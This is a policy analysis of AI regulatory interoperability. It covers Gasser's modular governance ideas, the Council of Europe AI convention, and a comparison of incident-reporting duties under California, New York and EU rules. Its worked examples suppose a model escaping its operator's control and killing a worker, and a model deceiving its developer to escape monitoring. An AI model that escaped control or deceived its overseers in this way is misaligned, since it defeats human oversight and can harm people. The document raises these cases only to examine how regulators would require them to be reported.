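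1. One or more governments identify the vetting of researchers as a problem to solve.
2. A group of experts, which may include government representatives, writes standards and a procedure that can work in several jurisdictions.
3. Each government reviews the module and declares that its decisions satisfy the government's own law.
4. The body that runs the module vets individual research projects.
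5. Each government enforces its own law against the platforms and periodically checks that the module still works.

The third step resembles mutual recognition, except that the governments accept a shared procedure instead of each other's rules. Riley and Ness think treaties take too long and require too much compromise to produce rules this specific. If each country works out the details alone, platforms may face conflicting requirements. Experts can also update a module without asking every legislature to amend its law.

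Riley and Ness also propose a module for audits. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of large platforms, but they point out that it does not set criteria for choosing competent auditors. Professional auditors, platform staff and civil society groups could write those criteria together. This would bring in people who know how platforms work, but it would also give companies a say in their own audits.

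A module helps only where the participating countries' laws have similar requirements. Riley and Ness wrote that countries could not effectively align their platform laws unless the US Congress passed major legislation. They also had in mind democracies that respect the rule of law, whereas Gasser's survey includes China. They were arguing for trying modularity, so Gasser's citation shows that someone had worked out the idea in detail, not that it had succeeded.

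### One treaty with two methods

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Gasser considers the convention the most important binding international initiative on AI and says its two ways of regulating private companies accommodate "global legal diversity".

The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to apply it to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. Each party must also address the risks from other private actors, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" consistent with the convention's purpose. Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later. Neither option lets a party weaken its existing international human rights obligations.

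Parties have begun to use both options. Norway and the EU chose to apply the principles and obligations to private actors, according to declarations listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them in its declaration. Most signatories have not yet declared a choice.

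The convention therefore shows that one treaty can allow different national methods, but not that those methods protect people equally well. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty does not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". CAIDP, an AI policy advocacy group, calls this a potentially significant loophole in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* and notes that countries outside Europe, including the United States, Japan and Canada, took part in the negotiations. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argues that the negotiating context affected how the treaty covers public and private actors. The flexibility may have helped attract signatures, although nobody can say who would have refused a stricter text.

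By late October 2026, 20 countries and the EU had signed the convention, but only the EU had ratified it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, according to Eunews. The EU is not a member state, so all three are still missing. Until the convention enters into force, nobody can observe whether the two methods work together in practice.

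### What has changed since March 2024

Gasser used five national and regional initiatives as his main reference points: the EU's AI Act, China's interim measures on generative AI, the Canadian and Brazilian bills, and the US executive order of October 2023. The AI Act became law in June 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. The Canadian bill failed. Raso (2025) calls it "dead" in *Interoperable AI Regulation*, a conference draft, and notes that Canadian legislators had wanted AI regulation to be "interoperable" across jurisdictions.

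These changes weaken the evidence for convergence more than they weaken the chapter's general picture. Gasser's leading examples of risk-based legislation were the EU's Act and the Canadian and Brazilian bills. Without the Canadian bill, only the EU's law and the Brazilian bill it inspired remain, which suggests European influence more than independent agreement. The executive order was his main evidence that the US federal government was moving in a similar direction. NIST's framework is older than the order and does not depend on it, but it creates no legal duties.

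The gap between the EU and the United States has probably widened. In April 2026 the European commissioner Magnus Brunner contrasted the EU's single AI Act with the lack of federal regulation in the United States, where states make their own rules (Axios' *Inside Europe's AI playbook* (2026)). The lack of a federal law makes modularity harder, because a shared audit or risk assessment needs a law on each side that accepts it. The EU might have to deal with individual American states, or with companies that adopt the shared audit or assessment voluntarily.

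The description of AI governance as polycentric has held up better. The loss of the executive order removed one centre of decision-making, but states, companies and international organisations continued to make rules. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes the field as rapidly expanding and increasingly fragmented.

### Gasser's later statements

Gasser took a firmer position in a September 2024 *Foreign Policy* essay written with Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford. They argue that experimentation is the right strategy, as long as regulators can learn from one another. In an extract quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *A Realist Perspective on AI Regulation* (2024), they concede that diverse rules raise transaction costs, but call others' warnings on behalf of consumers "a bit self-serving" and "analytically flawed".

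This applies to AI much the same argument for legal variety that Gasser made in 2015. The condition about learning matters because regulators can learn from each other's experiments only if the results are comparable. If two countries define an AI incident differently, regulators can't tell from the incident figures whose rules work better. Even people who favour diverse rules therefore have reason to want some common definitions and measurements.

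Asked in a newspaper interview whether AI would deepen the rift between nations and their value systems, Gasser called this "a real danger", according to TUM's *Chat GPT erfindet alles jedes Wort*. He distinguished a totalitarian Chinese system, a lightly regulated American one and a stricter European one, and said that many countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America had not yet chosen a model. His support for variety is compatible with his fear that nations will drift apart, but together they raise the old question of how much difference is best.

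Gasser and Mark Esposito also contributed to a 2024 white paper from the World Economic Forum. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* describes the paper as offering "implementable strategies" for policymakers and regulators. These strategies are more prescriptive than Gasser's chapter, but the paper is weaker evidence of his views because he was only one of its contributors.

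The more recent work is mainly about how law should change with technology. Gasser and Palfrey (2025) argue in *Advanced Introduction to Law and Digital Technologies* that digital innovation must develop in step with the law. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser (2026) suggest in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* that governing AI well may require "a rewiring of our regulatory processes and institutions", so that regulators constantly observe, learn and adjust.

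Such regulators could correct their mistakes sooner, but other countries might find it harder to work with them. A government that accepts a foreign safety test has to review that decision whenever the foreign regulator changes the test. Shared modules would reduce this problem if the participating countries updated them together, although each country would then have less freedom to experiment.

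## How well differing AI rules work together in practice

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (effective January 2027), and the EU's rules for general-purpose AI all require developers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents. Comparing these requirements provides a partial test of whether different AI rules can work together. Gasser did not discuss them in his 2024 chapter, so the test extends his idea to new cases.

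### Two meanings of interoperability

How well differing AI rules work together depends partly on what interoperability means. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) define regulatory interoperability as "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules". They wrote the report for CEIMIA, a Montreal centre of expertise on AI, with funding from Google.org. In a footnote, they treat overlap, similarity, harmonisation and interoperability as effectively the same, and say this simplifies the governance landscape. Gasser, by contrast, sees harmonisation as only one possible route to interoperability.

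The "framework interoperability" that Sabbah describes is closer to Gasser's idea. It means that different frameworks can "coexist and communicate with one another", which reduces friction and leaves each country some autonomy. But Sabbah also calls it interoperability when countries outside Europe copy large parts of the GDPR, so this definition does not exclude uniformity either. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* recommends audit results that are valid in several jurisdictions and standards that countries can adapt locally. These proposals fit Gasser's idea better than the report's own definition does.

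The two meanings can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two states pass identical reporting laws and each requires its own report. The rules are consistent, but a developer has to file twice. If the states instead had different forms and deadlines but accepted each other's reports, the rules would be less consistent, but the developer would file only once. California and New York are close to the first case.

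### One incident, three reports

Suppose a large developer offers the same model in California, New York and the EU. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the developer learns that the model escaped its operator's control at a German factory and caused a worker's death. The danger is over, but the developer does not yet know why it happened.

New York has the earliest deadline, 72 hours, which gives the developer until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March (New York State Senate, 2026). The EU allows 10 days for a death, until 11 March. California allows 15 days, until 16 March, according to the statute on Counsel Stack. If the model still posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York and California would also require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

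The EU's reporting deadlines depend on the type of harm. Its Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. If the same failure had also wrecked part of a power grid, the EU's deadline would have come before New York's.

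These deadlines come from a voluntary code. The AI Act itself requires developers to report "without undue delay", according to the text from the Future of Life Institute. A developer that has not signed the code must show the European Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, with exceptions |
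| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Deadline in this example | 15 days | 72 hours | 10 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Entries in the first report | 4 | The same 4 | 7 |
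| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Required |

A single report could cover much of this. Both states ask for the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The EU code asks for seven entries in the first report:

1. when the incident started and ended
2. the harm and the people it affected
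3. the chain of events
4. the model involved
5. the available material on the model's role
6. the developer's response
7. any action the developer recommends to the authorities

The EU's seven entries already include the date and the material for a plain statement. Adding the reasons for qualifying and the question about internal use would produce a nine-entry form that satisfies all three authorities. The developer would meet every deadline by sending it to all of them by the morning of 4 March.

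Only the EU would then require further reports. While the incident remained unresolved, the developer would have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks, so by 1 April and again by 29 April. If it resolved the incident on 30 April, it would have to submit a final report with a root cause analysis by 29 June.

No such common form exists. The European Commission published its own template in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). California directs developers to a separate portal (Cal OES, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*), and New York's new office must set up another. Illinois will add a fourth recipient in 2027, also with a 72-hour deadline, according to a comparison of these laws by METR (2026), which evaluates AI models.

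### What a common form would leave unsolved

The example works because all three sets of rules cover a death that follows a loss of control. Other incidents would fall under only one or two of them.

If a thief copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the EU code would require a report within five days. California and New York would require one only if the theft led to death, injury, or one of the large-scale harms that the states define as catastrophic. But if a model deceived its developer outside of testing to escape monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, both states would require a report even if nobody was hurt. Under the EU code, this would probably be only a near miss, because the code's deadlines all depend on actual harm or disruption.

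The lower computing threshold also brings more developers under the EU's rules. A company whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train would normally have to report to the AI Office but to neither state. The independent chairs of the EU code drafted it for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

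Penalties differ even more. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the ceiling for a developer with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. A developer that had to prioritise one deadline would have good reason to choose the EU's.

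Regulators might gain more than developers from common definitions. From 2027, California will publish annual anonymised totals of the incidents it reviews, and New York will do the same from 2028. The two states define incidents in nearly the same way, so their figures should be comparable. But a developer will often report the same incident to both states, and anonymised totals won't show which incidents appear twice, so adding them together may overestimate the number of incidents.

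A shared reference number would fix this if the agencies could exchange the underlying reports. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. New York's office already has discretion to pass incident reports to other government bodies.

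### Whether one law accepts compliance with another

California, New York and the EU do not accept a report to one of the others in place of their own. New York's law states that its duties apply in addition to those under other laws.

The American states do have what Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) calls "interoperability provisions", but these concern federal rules. They work in three steps:

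1. A state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter.
2. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. The state treats compliance with that standard as compliance with its own law, and a breach of it as a breach of state law.

In California and New York this covers only incident reports. Illinois also allows it for safety frameworks and independent audits.

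The provisions resemble mutual recognition, but they work in only one direction because the federal government promises nothing in return. They also anticipate federal standards that may never be adopted. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026. The law firm suggests that the provisions could also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law has displaced the state laws.

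The provisions require New York's office to withdraw its recognition if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions. Developers must also send the state a copy of every report they send to federal authorities, so the state would still learn of each incident. California could have recognised New York's reports on similar terms, since New York's deadline is shorter and the required contents are the same.

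New York achieved most of its compatibility with California by copying California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill with California's law or veto it. The compromise replaced much of the text but kept several of New York's provisions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) concludes that the result is "another unique state standard", mainly because of the 72-hour deadline.

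Copying another state's wording does help with public documents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' required safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical, while METR thinks New York requires more detail in the frameworks. Either way, a developer can write one framework that meets the stricter reading and publish it once for both states. But incident reports go to a particular agency in each state, so a developer must still file twice even if the rules are worded identically.

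The EU has reduced duplication within its own borders by centralising oversight, an option that is not available between the EU and California. Amendments in July 2026 made the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and expanded its role in receiving incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

### Crosswalks, standards and assessments

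A crosswalk is a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. NIST has produced several for its risk management framework, including one with Singapore for AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A crosswalk for incident reports would put California's "short and plain statement" next to the EU's entries on harm and the chain of events. It would help a company see what it can reuse, but no regulator would have to accept the reused document.

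Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gaps in AI Interoperability*, nevertheless criticise the "absence of official interoperability tools or regulatory crosswalk". Given NIST's tables, this criticism makes most sense for binding laws. They point out that Colorado and the EU classify high-risk AI differently, and that certification schemes may develop without agreeing to recognise one another's results. A crosswalk could show a company that the two classifications overlap, but not that Colorado will accept a European certificate.

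International standards have a limited legal role so far. Under the EU code, developers "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same ground. New York requires developers to describe how they incorporate such standards into their safety frameworks, but a certificate is not enough to comply. In its draft guidance on reporting incidents involving high-risk AI systems, the Commission tries to follow the OECD's common reporting framework where possible, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. The guidance does not apply to the general-purpose models in the example above.

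Recognising assessments is harder because they measure different things. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers. The auditor will check whether a developer wrote and followed its safety framework, but not whether its models are safe. The EU code, by contrast, calls for outside evaluators to test the risks of most new frontier models, and recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access. If the AI Office accepted an Illinois audit instead, it would learn whether the company had followed its procedures, but very little about what the model can do.

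Developers can reuse some evidence without any agreement between governments. California and New York require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A company could commission one thorough evaluation, submit it to the AI Office and summarise it for the two states. Sharing an evaluation would probably save more work than a crosswalk between the rules, since testing a model takes far longer than filling in a form. Each regulator would still draw its own conclusions from it.

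*AI Risk Manifests* (2026) proposes a machine-readable label that would give comparable measures of bias, energy use and data sources across jurisdictions. The label could serve as a credential only where regulators agreed to trust it.

The evidence that such tools lower costs is mostly indirect. Tech Policy Press' *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* cites a 2023 estimate from APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, that interoperable frameworks could increase cross-border AI services by 11 to 44 per cent a year. The range is very wide, and the estimate concerns trade, not what companies spend on compliance or whether people remain as well protected.

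CEIMIA also looked for lessons in older cases, including INSPIRE, an EU directive that required member states to make their environmental and geographical data compatible. According to CEIMIA's brief, the directive improved access to data and cross-border analysis, but countries implemented it unevenly and its technical rules proved rigid. The case supports the claim that common formats can be useful, and it also illustrates the lock-in problem that Palfrey and Gasser described. It is weaker evidence about AI safety, where regulators have to agree on what counts as dangerous as well as how to record it.

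### The Canadian critique

The legal scholar Jennifer Raso objects to the goal of interoperability itself, which Canadian legislators had set for their failed AI bill. In an article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*, Raso traces the concept to computing and argues that it brings a preference for harmony over discord and consistency over plurality. Engineers have good reason to want systems that exchange data smoothly. But in a democracy, communities with different views also use statutes to work out what a problem is, and Raso argues that this process needs disagreement.

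The argument is strongest against definitions like that of Faveri and colleagues, which make consistency the aim. It is weaker against Gasser, who thinks some friction between legal systems is useful. Raso's distinction between statutes and regulations suggests a compromise: legislators could debate which harms matter and who should be responsible for them, and leave report formats to an agency. New York does this to some extent, since its new office can write detailed rules and decide which federal standards to recognise. But policy and format can't always be separated. Deciding whether a report form should count the theft of a model's weights as an incident, for example, means deciding whether public authorities should know about that risk.

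A related objection is that interoperability pushes a country to make its law more like those of its large trading partners, as the EU's decisions on foreign privacy laws do. A smaller country may adopt a large market's definitions before its own legislature has debated them.

New York's experience gives the objection some support, even though no trade negotiation was involved. California legislated first, and New York started from California's text despite having a large economy of its own. But New York kept its shorter deadline, so legislators can align with another law without giving up every stricter rule. Canada has no statute to examine, so its case cannot settle the matter. The better safeguard is probably for legislators to state which foreign provisions they have adopted and why, so that opponents can challenge the choice.

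### Moving to the laxest regime

In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that companies facing demanding safety audits in one country may move development to another. He adds that fragmented rules may strengthen dominant companies, because large companies can afford lawyers for dozens of regulatory regimes and small ones cannot. The argument is plausible, but he offers no data on companies that have moved.

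Many AI rules apply based on where a company sells, so a developer has less reason to move its headquarters to a country with lax rules. It would still have to follow the stricter rules to sell in the markets that have them. The AI Act covers providers anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. New York's law covers models that anyone develops, deploys or operates there, even in part. California's law has no such territorial limit, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the law's drafters explicitly meant it to reach beyond the state.

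Some protections depend on location. California's law protects whistleblowers who work in California, so a company that moved its safety team elsewhere could leave those employees with weaker protection. A company could also develop a model abroad and use it only internally, without placing it on the European market. Regulatory arbitrage is therefore a more serious risk for rules about development than for rules about products.

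Marwala proposes interoperability as the remedy. Governments would recognise one another's core safety standards, and developers would keep auditable "governance passports" that record how they trained and tested their models. Passports would lower the cost of operating in several countries, which would help small companies most. But recognition can make arbitrage easier. If a strict country accepts approvals from a lax one, companies will seek approval in the lax country and sell in the strict one. The American states' insistence on equivalent or stricter standards is a sensible answer to this, although someone still has to judge whether two standards are equivalent.

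### Disagreement about rights

Suppose a model used for recruitment rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity. If this infringes EU law that protects fundamental rights, the EU code requires the developer to report it within 15 days. California's and New York's reporting rules for frontier models have no category for it. A common form could include a box for rights violations, but these two state laws would not require American developers to fill it in.

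Shared procedures cannot remove this difference, because the laws differ on what should count as an incident. Copying the AI Act might not remove it either. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute shares Gasser's doubts about copied laws. She is quoted in the institute's *The Global Race to Regulate AI* as saying that the Act's risk-based approach "won't necessarily port neatly" to other jurisdictions.

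Supporters of interoperability can reply that governments can cooperate without agreeing on everything. The American laws and the EU code all cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Regulators could share reports on these risks now and leave discrimination to each jurisdiction's law. That is a reasonable start, and it would have covered the death at the German factory.

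Subjects left outside the agreement are at a disadvantage, because officials tend to organise their staff, databases and working relationships around the incidents they share. Faveri and colleagues already worry that the shift in American policy from AI "safety" to AI "security" will sideline fairness and bias, which other countries consider important. If cooperation covers only the risks that every government recognises, a government that cares about discrimination will have to keep investigating it with its own money and evidence.
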